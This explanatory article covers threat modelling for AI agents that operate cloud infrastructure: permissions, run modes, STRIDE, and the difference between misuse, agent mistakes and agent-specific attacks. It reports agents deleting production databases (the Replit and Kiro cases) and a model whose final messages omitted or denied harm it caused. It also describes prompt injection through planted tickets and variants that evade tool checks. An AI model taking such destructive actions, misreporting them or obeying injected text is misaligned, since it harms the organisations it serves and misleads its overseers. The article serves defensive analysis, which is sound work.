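# Threat modelling for AI agents in cloud systems: misuse, agent mistakes and agent-specific attacks

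## What an agent does in a cloud system, and what a threat model is for

Threat modelling for AI agents in cloud systems means working out in advance what could go wrong when software built on a language model runs part of an organisation's computing infrastructure. The infrastructure is the servers, databases, networks and storage that the organisation rents from a provider such as Microsoft (whose cloud is Azure), Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Google, and manages over the internet. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can observe a system, decide what to do and act on it. A cloud system is autonomous when agents carry out some operating decisions without a person approving each one.

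Much of the work that agents take over in cloud systems is repair. *Building AI Agents for Autonomous Clouds* (Shetty, Chen and colleagues) describes the goal as "autonomous and self-healing clouds", where agents find which component failed and why, work that otherwise takes engineers considerable effort. Harm can come from people or programs misusing such an agent, from the agent's own faulty decisions, or from attacks that work only because an agent is there. A threat model is a structured account of what an organisation wants to protect, what could go wrong, who or what could cause it, and what the organisation does about it. To write one for an agent, the organisation first needs to know how the agent gets from receiving an alert to changing a server.

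### One operation, from alert to repair

Microsoft gives a worked example for its Azure SRE Agent (site reliability engineering, the job of keeping services running). At 3:47 a.m., PagerDuty, a product that pages engineers when something breaks, sends an alert about high memory use on a web service named prod-api. The agent acknowledges the alert and reads the service's telemetry (its logs, metrics and request traces). Memory use is at 94% and has been climbing for two hours. The deployment history shows no recent release, so a bad code change looks less likely. The agent's notes on past incidents include a similar one from January, which a restart resolved.

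The agent recommends a restart based on that evidence. An engineer approves, the agent sends the command to Azure, the service restarts, and a new reading shows memory at 42%. The agent then marks the incident as resolved, as a tired human engineer might have done. It established only that a restart had worked before, not why memory was climbing, so the same alert may well fire again next week.

This cycle is the observe–decide–act loop, which *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls observe–plan–execute. The result of each action becomes the next observation. If the restart had failed, the model would have received the error message and chosen another step. Everything the model works from (the alert, the log lines, the old incident notes) reaches it as text. An attacker who can write some of that text can try to pass it off as an instruction,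 a technique called indirect prompt injection.

An agent can read from many systems. AWS's equivalent product, DevOps Agent, begins investigating when an alert triggers. It reads data from Amazon's own monitoring service and outside ones such as Datadog and Splunk, as well as from code repositories and the pipelines that deploy new code. It can then post its findings and a suggested repair plan to the ticket that started the investigation.

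### Four interfaces over one set of calls

A cloud customer cannot walk up to a server and press a button. Every change goes through the control plane, the interfaces through which customers create, change and delete cloud resources. Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*, describe four that engineers commonly use:

- A software development kit is a library for a language such as Python. One line of a program can create a virtual machine, which is a rented computer that exists in software.
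- A command line accepts typed commands, and suits quick one-off jobs.
- Infrastructure as code is a file that declares the result an engineer wants, say three virtual machines behind a firewall. A tool such as Terraform compares the file with what exists and works out the steps.
- A web console shows the same resources as pages with buttons.

All four interfaces work through the provider's API (application programming interface), a set of web requests that read data or create, update or destroy resources. Providers and toolmakers built the interfaces on top of the API for convenience. Yang and colleagues compare the API to the system calls of an operating system, because anything the cloud lets a customer do must eventually become an API request. For example, clicking "restart" in the console and typing a restart command both send the provider the same kind of request.

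Agents tend to use interfaces made for programs. When Yang and colleagues had prototype agents create virtual machines, the command-line agent took 1.6 steps on average and the one clicking through the web console took 46. Those prototypes ran on models of the GPT-4 generation, so their success rates are out of date, but the gap in steps comes largely from the console, where each click brings up a new page to read. Azure SRE Agent works through the command line, and Microsoft says it can run anything there that a person can.

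The shared API mostly helps defenders, because they can check and record every change at one point. But since every interface leads to the same API, blocking one achieves little if the agent can reach another. Azure SRE Agent refuses to run delete commands or any command that touches the store for passwords and keys. Microsoft applies those refusals to the agent's commands, whereas a permission applies at the provider, whichever route the request took. An agent that should never delete a database is therefore safer without permission to delete it than with a filter on its commands.

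The API request also contains little information about why the agent made it. In an example from Li and colleagues, agent A must permanently delete a virtual machine, while agent B must delete the same machine and build a replacement. If B's deletion arrives first, A's fails because the machine no longer exists. B then builds the replacement, and A retries and deletes it. If A's deletion arrives first, B rebuilds a machine that A was meant to remove permanently. Each request is valid when it arrives, and the provider cannot tell which agent's purpose should take priority. Li and colleagues are building a layer called CloudWeaver that checks requests from all sessions against a shared record of the system before passing them on.

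### Identities, roles and permissions

The provider decides whether to carry out a request based on who sent it. Each request carries proof of an identity, which may belong to a person or a program. A permission allows an identity to take a certain action on a certain resource, such as restarting one web service. Because a large account has thousands of possible permissions, administrators bundle them into roles and assign a role to an identity over some scope. On Azure, that scope can be a single resource, a resource group (a folder of related resources) or a subscription, which can hold many resource groups.

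An Azure SRE Agent starts with the Reader role, which lets it view resources but not change them. If an administrator then gives it the Contributor role on a resource group, it can manage everything in that group. Microsoft advises starting with a single resource and reserving subscription-wide access for development and testing. This advice follows the principle of least privilege, which means giving each identity only the permissions its task needs. The aim is to limit the blast radius, which is everything that could be damaged if one component were compromised or acted wrongly. Permission to assign roles deserves extra caution. The agent's available commands include one that assigns roles, so an agent whose identity has this permission could expand its own access.

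The agent can, however, gain permissions beyond those its roles grant. When its identity lacks a permission, Microsoft lets it ask to use a person's permissions through a mechanism called on-behalf-of. Only users with the agent's administrator role can agree to this. A threat model that lists only the agent's roles therefore omits the administrators who can lend it their permissions.

AWS's agent takes on a separate role in each connected account, and AWS recommends giving these roles only the read permissions an investigation needs. The agent needs an additional role to make changes. In Classmethod's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, an engineer used this feature to repair a broken network route. The additional role defined the agent's maximum permissions, and each run received a temporary, narrower set that covered only the operations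 the engineer had approved. The engineer also tried to have the agent open a firewall to incoming traffic, but the agent could not do so because that operation was not on the supported list.

One agent may now have access to several clouds at once. According to Microsoft's *azure sre agent* blog, at its Ignite conference in November 2026 the company gave the agent its own identity in Entra, Microsoft's directory of users and programs, and previewed connectors that let it investigate systems on AWS and Google Cloud. The agent takes on roles in those clouds, so customers don't have to store long-lived access keys. Its session name in the AWS logs is the same across investigations, so an auditor can use it to identify the agent but needs other records to tell which incident prompted the request.

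### Advising a person and acting alone

An agent's permission to make a change is separate from whether it must ask for approval first. Microsoft's *User roles* page describes three layers of control: what each user may do with the agent, what the agent may reach in Azure, and whether the agent seeks approval before acting. Microsoft calls the approval settings run modes. In Review mode, the agent proposes a change and waits for an administrator to approve or deny it. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports afterwards. The agent needs permission to make the change in both modes, so an Autonomous agent without it still stops to request temporary access.

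The split between the modes is less clean than their names suggest. In Review mode, the agent asks for approval only before changing Azure infrastructure. Unless the customer adds further controls, it relies on its own reasoning and instructions to send emails, post messages and query outside data sources. An agent that advises about servers may therefore send information out of the company without anyone approving it.

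A new agent starts in Review mode, but each incident response plan has its own setting, which overrides the agent's and defaults to Autonomous. The plan is the configuration that tells the agent how to handle a type of alert. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents, and two to four weeks of watching the agent's proposals before switching any trigger to Autonomous. A team that accepts the form's defaults for a production system therefore gets Autonomous mode, against Microsoft's recommendation, though the agent still cannot change anything until someone grants it write access.

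Other products are closer to the advising end. A version of the Azure agent inside the portal for container apps has been in preview since November. It uses the identity of the person who opened it, asks before it reads anything and never changes a resource. In Classmethod's test of the AWS agent, every write needed an operator's approval. Approval involves a person in the decision, but that person sees the agent's summary. In the prod-api example, the engineer had only three lines of evidence, all chosen by the agent.

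### How widely agents operate clouds in late 2026

The three largest Western cloud providers all sell agents for operating and troubleshooting cloud systems. Microsoft made Azure SRE Agent generally available on 10 March 2026 (Jain, 2026, *Announcing general availability for the Azure SRE Agent*). AWS's agent is also out of preview and can now investigate systems on Azure and in customers' own data centres.

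The largest usage figures come from Microsoft's own operations. *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026), published in August, reports that the agent has been used across more than 3,000 internal services and on more than 1.5 million incidents, with "up to 50%" resolved without human intervention. The announcement does not define "resolved", specify whether 50% is the overall rate or the best that some services achieved, or report how many repairs made things worse. Even if the rate were much lower, unattended repair would be routine inside a major cloud provider. There is less evidence from customers. InEight, a software company that Microsoft cites, reports spending 80% less time investigating incidents, but that figure covers diagnosis, not unsupervised changes.

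### What a threat model asks

Security engineers were using threat modelling to examine systems long before agents arrived. They usually work through four questions popularised by the security engineer Adam Shostack.

The team answers the question "What are we building?" by drawing the system's components, the data that moves between them, and the trust boundaries. Data and requests that cross a trust boundary should be checked before anyone trusts them. For prod-api, the drawing would include the service, its telemetry store, the agent, the agent's identity, the control plane and the engineer on call. One trust boundary runs between the public internet and the service, because anyone can send the service a request.

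The team asks what can go wrong, going through the drawing piece by piece and writing down how each part could fail or be attacked. It then decides what to do about each entry. It can remove the risky feature, add a safeguard, shift the risk to someone else, or accept the risk and record why. Finally, the team checks how well it did by testing whether the safeguards work and whether the drawing still matches the system, which in a cloud account can change in an afternoon.

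The second question is the hard one, because people who start from a blank page tend to list whatever they read about last. In 1999, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg, then at Microsoft, devised a checklist for it called STRIDE. Each letter stands for a way of breaking one property that a secure system should have.

| Threat | Property it breaks | Example in a cloud account |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | An intruder with a stolen access key sends requests as an engineer. |
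| Tampering | Integrity | Someone edits an infrastructure file so that the next deployment exposes a database to the internet. |
| Repudiation | Accountability | An operator deletes a server and can deny it, because the whole team shares one login. |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A storage folder with public access leaks customer records. |
| Denial of service | Availability | A runaway program uses up the account's quota, and the team cannot add servers during a surge. |
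| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A program that may assign roles makes itself an administrator. |

STRIDE works well on ordinary software partly because of two assumptions that its diagrams rarely show. One is that code follows fixed paths. An engineer can read a restart script and list every request it could send, so any other request from it is a sign of tampering or a bug. Microsoft contrasts Azure SRE Agent with rigid scripts because the agent may respond to the same symptom by restarting a service in one case and adding capacity in another. An engineer therefore can't list the agent's possible requests by reading its code. It is safest to assume that the agent could send any request that its identity permits and its filters let through.

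The other assumption is that people make the decisions. Clouds have long had rules that add servers when traffic rises, but an engineer chose the threshold and the response. Decisions that needed judgement went to a person, who could question an odd line in a log and ask a colleague how it got there. In the traditional diagram, telemetry informs that person, who must judge it before the permission to act is used. An autonomous agent reads the telemetry, decides what to do and has permission to do it.

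Suppose such an agent misreads its metrics and restarts a healthy payment service in the middle of the day. The agent's identity is genuine, its permission is valid, nobody has altered any data and the log is complete. A team can classify the outage as denial of service under STRIDE, but if it uses the checklist to look for an adversary, it will not find one.

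## Three sources of harm and how to tell them apart

The payment-service outage came from the agent's own bad decision. An engineer could have caused the same restart by naming the wrong service, or an outsider could have caused it by putting a false maintenance notice where the agent would read it. Customers would see the same failed payments in all three cases, but the company would need to fix something different in each.

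Misuse is harm that a person or a calling program causes by using the agent or its interfaces wrongly, on purpose or by accident. A calling program is any software that sends the agent requests, such as an alerting tool. Many forms of misuse existed before agents, such as an intruder using a stolen access key or an administrator accidentally giving a program too broad a role.

An agent mistake, or agent-logic bug, is a faulty decision by the agent or a fault in the logic around it that causes harm without an attacker. That logic includes the code and settings that determine what the model reads and which tools it has.

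An agent-specific attack works only because an agent reads, remembers, decides or holds permissions in the system. For example, a line in a log file becomes dangerous when an agent that reads the log might take the line for an instruction and has permission to delete servers.

This three-way split is a working classification with no established author. It is useful mainly because each source of harm needs a different test and a different fix.

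| | Misuse | Agent mistake | Agent-specific attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who intends the harm | The user or caller, or nobody if it was an error | Nobody | An attacker, who may have no account on the system |
| Where the fault lies | In the request, or in the access that someone set up | In the agent's decision, or the code and settings around the model | In a route by which the attacker can steer the agent |
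| Was the action authorised? | The permissions usually allow it, though the requester may have had no right to ask | The permissions allow it, but nobody wanted it | The agent's permissions allow it, but the attacker has no right to it |
| What the logs show | A valid request that matches what someone asked for | A valid request that nobody asked for, with no sign of outside influence | A valid request, often after the agent read something the attacker wrote |
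| Can it be reproduced? | Usually, by repeating the request | Sometimes, because the model's choice varies between runs | Sometimes, and only with the attacker's contribution in place |
| What repairs it | Narrower access, checks on requests, training for users | Better inputs and instructions, limits on actions, tests on normal work | Closing the attacker's route and limiting what the agent can do |

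"Authorised" can mean that the sender's permissions cover a request, which the cloud provider checks, or that someone in the organisation who is entitled to decide wants the action done. The provider usually allows the request in cases of misuse, agent mistakes and agent-specific attacks alike, so a team that searches its logs only for refused requests will miss most incidents.

### One deleted database, three routes

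Suppose an online shop keeps its orders in a production database called orders-db, and its operations agent has permission to delete databases. At 2:10 on a Sunday morning, orders-db disappears.

The deletion of orders-db could have been misuse. In that case, the engineer on call wanted to save money and told the agent to delete the database, believing it was the test copy. The engineer confirmed when the agent asked.

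It could have been an agent mistake. The agent was running a scheduled task to remove unused databases. The shop had closed its checkout for maintenance, so orders-db had received no connections for six hours, and the agent concluded that nobody used it.

It could also have been an agent-specific attack. In this case, the same scheduled task ran while orders-db was busy, but the agent also read support tickets, which any customer can write. One customer had filed a ticket that looked like an internal notice retiring the database, and the agent treated it as the company's decision.

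In each case the provider's log gains one entry with the agent's identity, a delete operation, the name orders-db and a result of "succeeded". The entries differ only in details such as the request number. As in the virtual-machine example from Li and colleagues, an investigator can't tell from the request why it was made.

The investigator therefore has to look at records from before the API call:

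- **Did the agent send the request?** Someone who copied the agent's credentials could send the same request from another machine. The agent would then have decided nothing, and the case would be misuse.
- **What did anyone ask the agent to do?** The conversation, the scheduled task and the approval record answer this. An instruction that names orders-db points to the engineer.
- **What did the agent read before it acted, and who could write it?** A support ticket from a stranger deserves more suspicion than a metric from the provider.
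- **Would the agent delete the database again without the suspected cause?** This one takes an experiment.

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, ran such experiments on publicly reported incidents. In one, from July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted SaaStr's production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. According to the report, the cause was that development work and the live site shared a database. The researchers built an offline copy in which running the software's tests would wipe the production records. They also built a control that was identical except that its tests used a temporary database. Current models wiped the records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions, which is good evidence for the reported cause.

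They express the effect of a suspected hazard H on a harm h as a difference between two probabilities:

Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(not H)]

The "do" means that the experimenter deliberately adds or removes the hazard, rather than just comparing sessions where it happened to be present or absent. For orders-db, the investigator would rerun the task in a copy of the system, first with the customer's ticket and then with neutral text of the same length in its place.

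One rerun of each is not enough, since the model may choose differently the next time. Even 15 reruns without a deletion are consistent with a true deletion rate of about 20%, and 30 reruns with a rate of about 11% (the upper ends of 95% confidence intervals). Five reruns without a deletion are therefore very weak evidence, and too little to close a case on.

Finding the planted ticket doesn't prove that it caused the deletion either, because the agent may have read the customer's notice, ignored it and deleted the database for some other reason. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt twelve known prompt-injection exploits, the injected text reached the model in 108 of the 166 sessions with logs, but harm followed in only 2 of all 180 sessions.

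Asking the agent is even less helpful. In 77 of 136 sessions where Gemini 3.5 Flash had caused harm, its final message left out or denied the harm. The investigator should treat the agent's explanation as a lead and check it against the state of the system.

Harm may also have more than one cause. The researchers took 208 harmful sessions, went back to the harmful step and changed one thing at a time. At least one change removed the harm in 118 sessions, and in 62 of those, two or more different changes each worked. So in the orders-db case, the agent may have misjudged an idle database, and a misleading ticket may have made that mistake more likely.

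### Ordinary inputs and chosen inputs

Mistakes and attacks also differ mathematically. Let x be everything the agent reads while handling one task, p(x) how often that input occurs in normal operation, and h(x) the expected harm when it does (the chance of a wrong action multiplied by its cost). The expected harm from mistakes is an average over normal inputs:

harm per task from mistakes = Σ p(x) × h(x)

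An attacker doesn't care how often an input normally occurs. If A is the set of inputs that the attacker can get in front of the agent, the attacker can pick the worst of them:

harm per task under attack = the largest h(x) among the inputs in A

Suppose the shop's agent handles 1,000 alerts a month, and a wrongly deleted database costs $500,000. The numbers below are invented.

| What the agent reads | Share of normal alerts | Chance of a wrong deletion |
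|---|---|---|
| A routine alert | 99% | 0 |
| An alert about a production database with an old "temporary" label | 0.999% | 1 in 1,000 |
| An alert with text that resembles an approved retirement notice | 0.001% | 80% |

The average chance of a wrong deletion is 0.00999 × 0.001 + 0.00001 × 0.8, or about 18 in a million. That means one lost database every four and a half years and an expected cost of about $9 per alert. Many companies would accept that risk from a human operator. But an attacker who can write the third kind of alert has an 80% chance of succeeding on the first attempt, so the expected loss from that attempt is $400,000.

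Reducing the average may not make the attack any less likely to succeed. If the shop corrects its old labels, the average falls from 18 in a million to 8, but the attacker still succeeds 80% of the time. If the shop instead trains the agent to be suspicious of retirement notices and cuts that 80% to 8%, the attacker can try again. With n independent attempts, each with success chance q, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, so at 8%, nine attempts give the attacker better than even odds.

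The worst case depends on what the attacker can reach. Someone who can trigger alerts but can't write the text in them might be limited to the old labels, where one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. Removing the agent's permission to delete databases reduces the deletion risk to zero in every row of the table, whoever wrote the alert.

Wang and colleagues' measurements also suggest this. They tested checks on the agent's tools, such as lists of permitted actions and spending caps, and then wrote variants of some cases to get around those checks. Their results for five models add up to harm in 26 of 730 sessions with the original cases (under 4%) and 98 of 352 with the variants (28%). The two rates aren't directly comparable because the variants cover only some of the cases. Still, many of the checks matched the form of an action, so a variant could get past them by changing only the form. For instance,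 one check relied on a website's list of paths that automated visitors should avoid. The variant put the data at an unlisted path, and GPT-5.6-luna fetched it in all three sessions.

Even so, most of the recorded harmful incidents did not involve an attack. Of 72 incidents in the same catalogue that harmed someone in the real world, 62 had no attacker and 2 were prompt injections. Of 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products, 76 were prompt injections. The formulas would predict roughly this difference, because researchers look for the worst input, as an attacker would, while agents at work mostly receive ordinary ones. The catalogue relies on public reports and leaves out agents that did what a malicious owner wanted, so it can't be used to estimate how common misuse is. A threat model needs both the average and the worst case, and a good score on one is weak evidence about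 the other.

### Sorting by attacker, by component or by authority

Most published schemes sort the risks differently. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a March review of the ways to attack agents, starts from who the adversary is and arrives at five classes:

- An external attacker has no special access and sends the agent prompts or links like any other user.
- A malicious content provider controls a web page, document or data source that the agent reads.
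- A supply-chain attacker tampers with something the agent depends on, such as a plugin or the model itself.
- An insider or developer has direct access to the agent's configuration, instructions or passwords.
- A compromised service is an outside system, such as an email account, that the agent trusts and an attacker now controls.

This is a good way to work out what belongs in set A. The customer who wrote the false ticket is a content provider and can reach whatever the agent reads from tickets. A developer can reach far more. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a coarser version with three levels of access. An attacker may be outside the system, able to give the agent input, or able to change its internal parts.

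A list of adversaries has no natural place for the agent that deleted an idle database, because no adversary was involved. Dehghantanha does cover honest errors by staff, by including both misuse and error under insiders. But that puts the engineer who confused two databases in the same class as a saboteur, and the company would probably want to treat the two differently.

In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, published in September 2026, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues give each threat four kinds of label: the affected part of the system, the boundary that the attack or the authority crosses, the security property it violates, and the type of agent on which researchers have tested it. They allow several labels of each kind and object to single-label schemes because an attack may enter in one place and do its damage in another. For example, text from an outside tool might distort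 the agent's reasoning, stay in its memory and cause an unauthorised action days later.

For the false ticket, a team might label the agent's reasoning and the database as the affected parts, the line between customer text and the agent as the boundary, and integrity and availability as the violated properties. The team can use these labels to decide where to put a check, which it couldn't do from the word "attack" alone. But the labels don't record the order of events or their cause. The idle-database deletion would get most of the same labels, so an investigator would still have to find out why the agent acted.

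*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026), which covers cloud-hosted agents, poses a more serious challenge to sorting harms by source. Goel assumes agents are "benign but fallible" and argues that many of the risks come from giving them more authority than their task needs. Excess authority makes accidents worse and attacks more rewarding. In a small test with GPT-5.1, an agent used a general command shell in 40% of runs when reading and writing files would have been enough. It followed instructions planted in files in 90% of runs. Each figure rests on ten runs of a model that is now about a year old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The design is still informative because both results stem from the same habit of giving agents powerful tools.

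If removing a permission would have saved orders-db on every route, the company doesn't need to know which route it was to decide about that permission. But an operations agent needs some powerful permissions to be useful. For those, the company has to know the route to decide whether to retrain its engineers, test the agent on quiet databases or stop it from treating customers' tickets as instructions. It also has to know whether someone is likely to try again.

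### The Kiro dispute

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, failed in one region in mainland China. The *Financial Times* connected the failure to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to TechTarget, the story ran on 19 February 2026 and Amazon replied publicly the next day.

GeekWire summarises the newspaper's account, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro make changes to a system. The agent decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention and the resulting outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

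Amazon attributes the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not to AI. It argues that the misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or a manual change. It calls the interruption brief without giving a duration, and reports that no customer enquired about it. The company has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. In CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, a spokesperson added that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before any action and that users configure which actions it can take.

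The two sides also disagreed about a second outage. Amazon called the claim that another event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Amazon therefore disputed which part of the company had the problem, but did not address what role an AI tool played in it.

The two accounts of the December outage conflict less than the argument over them suggests. Neither includes an attacker, so the outage wasn't an agent-specific attack. Amazon describes a person who set up access wrongly, which is misuse by error. The newspaper's sources describe an agent that made a drastic choice, which is an agent mistake if a competent engineer in the same position would have chosen otherwise. Amazon does not deny in its statement that Kiro deleted the environment. The deletion required both a role broad enough to allow it and someone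 or something to use that role.

Amazon is right that the same role would have let a person do the same damage, but a person might not have decided to delete the environment. The only safeguard Amazon names concerns access to production. If Kiro's judgement was also at fault, the company would need to test how the agent chooses between repairing an environment and replacing it.

Wang and colleagues' category of "unchecked authority" covers an agent that takes a high-impact action without the confirmation or limits that a human process would require. Both accounts of the outage fit this description, so the category applies whichever is right. But when the researchers tried to rebuild the deletion as a cloud-operations task, none of their models repeated it. They attribute this to missing context, since the public reports describe the harmful command but very little of the session before it.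 The failed replication doesn't rule out an error by Kiro or show that the newspaper was wrong.

A similar disagreement followed within weeks. According to Fortune (2026), internal Amazon documents seen by CNBC and the *Financial Times* listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone removed the reference before the meeting the documents were written for. Amazon said publicly that only one of the incidents had involved AI, and that its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have.

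Amazon sells these agents, so it has a commercial reason to blame access rather than the agent. The newspaper's sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't judge how much they saw. The role's permissions, the approval record and the agent's session from that day would probably resolve the December case, but Amazon's statement includes none of them. Until such records appear, it is sensible for a threat model to record both that a person granted too much access and that an agent may have used it badly.

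## Misuse by people and calling programs

If Amazon's account of the Kiro outage is right, the misuse happened when someone set up a role, before the agent deleted anything. Misuse can also begin with a request to the agent: an employee may ask for something harmful, an outsider may give it commands using stolen credentials, a hurried engineer may give it a careless order, or a program may call it in a way that nobody planned for.

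Companies already have controls for bad requests. Besides permissions, they use authentication, which establishes who or what is sending a request, and rate limits, which cap how many requests a sender can make in a given time. They also audit requests by recording them and reviewing them later. Audits can expose harm and deter people, but they seldom prevent the first harmful action.

### An employee asks for something harmful

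Suppose a support manager at the online shop is about to join a competitor. She signs in to the operations agent and asks it to copy the customer database to a storage account belonging to "our new analytics partner". The agent finds the database and asks the cloud provider to copy it to the outside account. The provider checks that the agent has permission to do this and makes the copy.

Authentication doesn't help, because she is who she claims to be. A check of her own permissions should stop the request if she isn't allowed to copy the database herself. An agent that copies it for her anyway is a confused deputy, a program that uses its own permissions at the request of someone who lacks them. If her job includes exporting customer data, she passes the permission check too, and the shop needs a rule against sending data to unapproved accounts or has to rely on audit.

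Researchers who design permission systems for agents have mostly focused on adversaries other than the user. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 systems that let users set limits on an agent. The adversaries in those designs are outside data, third-party tools, the agent's provider and, most often, the agent itself, which the designers treat as well-meaning but fallible. None of the designs includes a malicious user. That makes sense for a personal assistant, whose user sets limits to protect their own data, but a company also needs limits that the user can't change.

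### An outsider uses stolen credentials

Suppose an intruder tricks the shop's on-call engineer into revealing a login. The intruder signs in as the engineer, asks the agent which databases hold payment details, and asks it to create an administrator account "for a contractor". The agent saves the intruder hours of exploring an unfamiliar system.

Authentication should stop this, for example by requiring a second proof of identity or making credentials expire quickly. If it fails, the engineer's and the agent's permissions determine how much damage is possible. An audit may also reveal the misuse, since an on-call engineer rarely needs to ask which databases exist.

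Stolen identities are a common way into clouds. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report*, identity compromise was behind 83% of compromises in the second half of 2025. In one attack, intruders used language models to automate the search for credentials and went from a developer's computer to full control of a cloud account in under 72 hours. They abused the trust between the cloud and a service that tests and releases code. Narrower permissions for that service would have helped at that step, but a second proof of identity at staff login probably would not have, because the cloud was already set to trust the service.

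Some attackers want computing power more than data. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attacker who found an exposed access token for GitHub, a site that hosts code, and used it to start costly graphics-processor machines at the victim's expense. A low quota for such machines would have limited the bill.

### Someone gives a careless order

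Suppose an engineer tells the agent to "clean up everything we don't need in the test group". The agent lists the resources in the group, judges that 40 are unused and sends a delete request for each. One request removes a database that a colleague uses for the monthly accounts. At a command line, the engineer would have had to name each resource or at least write a rule for choosing them.

Whether this is misuse or an agent mistake depends on how a competent engineer would have understood the order. The agent should have left the database alone if it was labelled "accounts, do not delete", but if nothing distinguished it from abandoned test data, the fault lies mainly in the order.

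Permissions are the best existing control here. The shop could let the agent delete only resources labelled "temporary". A limit of five deletions per task would also have reduced the damage, though the accounts database could still have been among the five.

People can be careless with permissions too. Michael and Roesner cite earlier research in which users granted more access than necessary when permission prompts overwhelmed them. If a company makes its agent ask for every small permission, users may therefore grant it very broad ones.

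### A program calls outside its intended use

Suppose a faulty update makes the shop's monitoring tool resend the same alert every ten seconds. The agent treats each alert as a new incident and adds another server. After an hour and 360 alerts, the shop is paying for hundreds of servers it doesn't need.

A rate limit should stop this. One common design gives each caller an allowance of *b* requests, which refills at *r* requests per hour up to that maximum. Over *t* hours, the caller can then make at most

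b + r × t

requests. With an allowance of 5 and a refill rate of 6 per hour, the broken monitoring tool gets at most 11 alerts through in the first hour. Grouping alerts about the same fault into one incident would help even more.

A rate limit can't prevent damage that takes only one request. Suppose a developer writes a weekly reporting script and, to save time, gives it the access key of the tool that deploys new code. A bug makes the script delete a storage folder instead of listing it. The cloud interface accepts the request because the deployment tool is allowed to delete folders. The script should have had its own identity with read-only permission. Sharing the key also makes the audit log misleading, because the log records the deployment tool's identity and an investigator would start with the wrong program.

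### The requester disappears from the log

When a support manager copies a database herself, the cloud provider's log records her name, but when she asks an agent to do it, the log may record only the agent's name. If 200 employees can use that agent, the log entry alone doesn't show which of them made the request.

Her words may be missing as well. For the clean-up order, the provider's log contains 40 precise delete requests, but the vague sentence that produced them is in the agent's conversation history, if the shop kept it. To an auditor with only the provider's log, the deletions would look like a deliberate purge.

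The agent also supplies skill that the requester may lack. The support manager might not know how to copy a cloud database, and her ignorance used to protect the shop, although nobody had designed it as a control. Some evidence suggests that skill matters less among outside attackers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that "orchestration" now separates high-risk from low-risk actors better than technical skill does. The sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught, and it is weak evidence about employees. Still, an agent built to turn plain requests into cloud commands presumably helps an unskilled insider at least as much as an outside attacker.

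If each agent has its own identity, people reading the log can tell agents apart, but the log still doesn't contain the name of the person who made the request. Google has a tutorial in which developers deploy an agent, inspect its identity and check that it has only the permissions it needs.

### Keeping the requester attached

Delegated identity means that the agent acts for a particular person and the provider can see both of them. An internet standard from 2020, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, provides one way to do it:

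1. The employee signs in and receives a token, a signed piece of data that proves who she is.
2. The agent sends her token and proof of its own identity to the company's identity service.
3. The identity service returns a new, short-lived token that contains her name as the subject and the agent's as the actor.
4. The agent attaches the new token to its request. The provider checks it and records both names.

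The standard distinguishes delegation from impersonation, in which the agent receives a token that contains only the employee's name. Under impersonation, the employee's limits still apply to the agent, but an investigator can't tell whether she or the agent chose the command.

| How the agent sends the request | Identity in the log | Permissions that apply |
|---|---|---|
| As itself | The agent | The agent's |
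| As the employee (impersonation) | The employee | The employee's |
| For the employee (delegation) | Both | Those that both hold, if the company configures it that way |

The company has to choose that last rule, because recording two names doesn't by itself restrict anything. It can go further and add a limit for the task:

allowed actions = person's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ task's permissions

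The symbol ∩ means that an action must appear in every set. If the support manager may only view orders, an agent that can view, copy and delete orders may only view them while working for her.

Delegating a person's permissions to an agent can also widen the agent's access, as when an administrator lends theirs to Azure SRE Agent through the on-behalf-of mechanism. A threat model should therefore record whether delegation narrows or widens the agent's access, since vendors may use similar names for both.

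Delegated identity does not cover every case. The 3:47 a.m. alert about prod-api came from a program, so there was no employee to name. The best substitute is probably to record the calling program, the incident number and the person responsible for the response plan. Stolen credentials are a worse problem, because the log will contain the victim's name and the investigator may suspect an innocent engineer. If a careless administrator gives the order, the agent keeps nearly all the access it had before, because the administrator's own permissions are broad.

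For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 specialists from industry, government and civil society to rank what the field should do. Detailed, auditable permission frameworks for agents came third in importance. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that could profit from that recommendation. They disclose this, and the paper was independently reviewed because of it.

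### Attackers who bring their own agent

An outsider who takes over the shop's agent gets its permissions and the information it has about the system, but the shop can still read the conversation, reduce the agent's permissions or switch it off. Attackers who bring their own agent must find credentials or a software flaw themselves, but they choose the model, its instructions and how fast it works. The shop then sees only the requests that reach its systems.

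Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on 8 September 2026, describes a case from the second quarter of that year that Google's incident responders investigated. According to SiliconANGLE, a suspected financially motivated attacker broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure, then combined an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of agent instructions into a system for collecting credentials. The system used text files as its playbooks.

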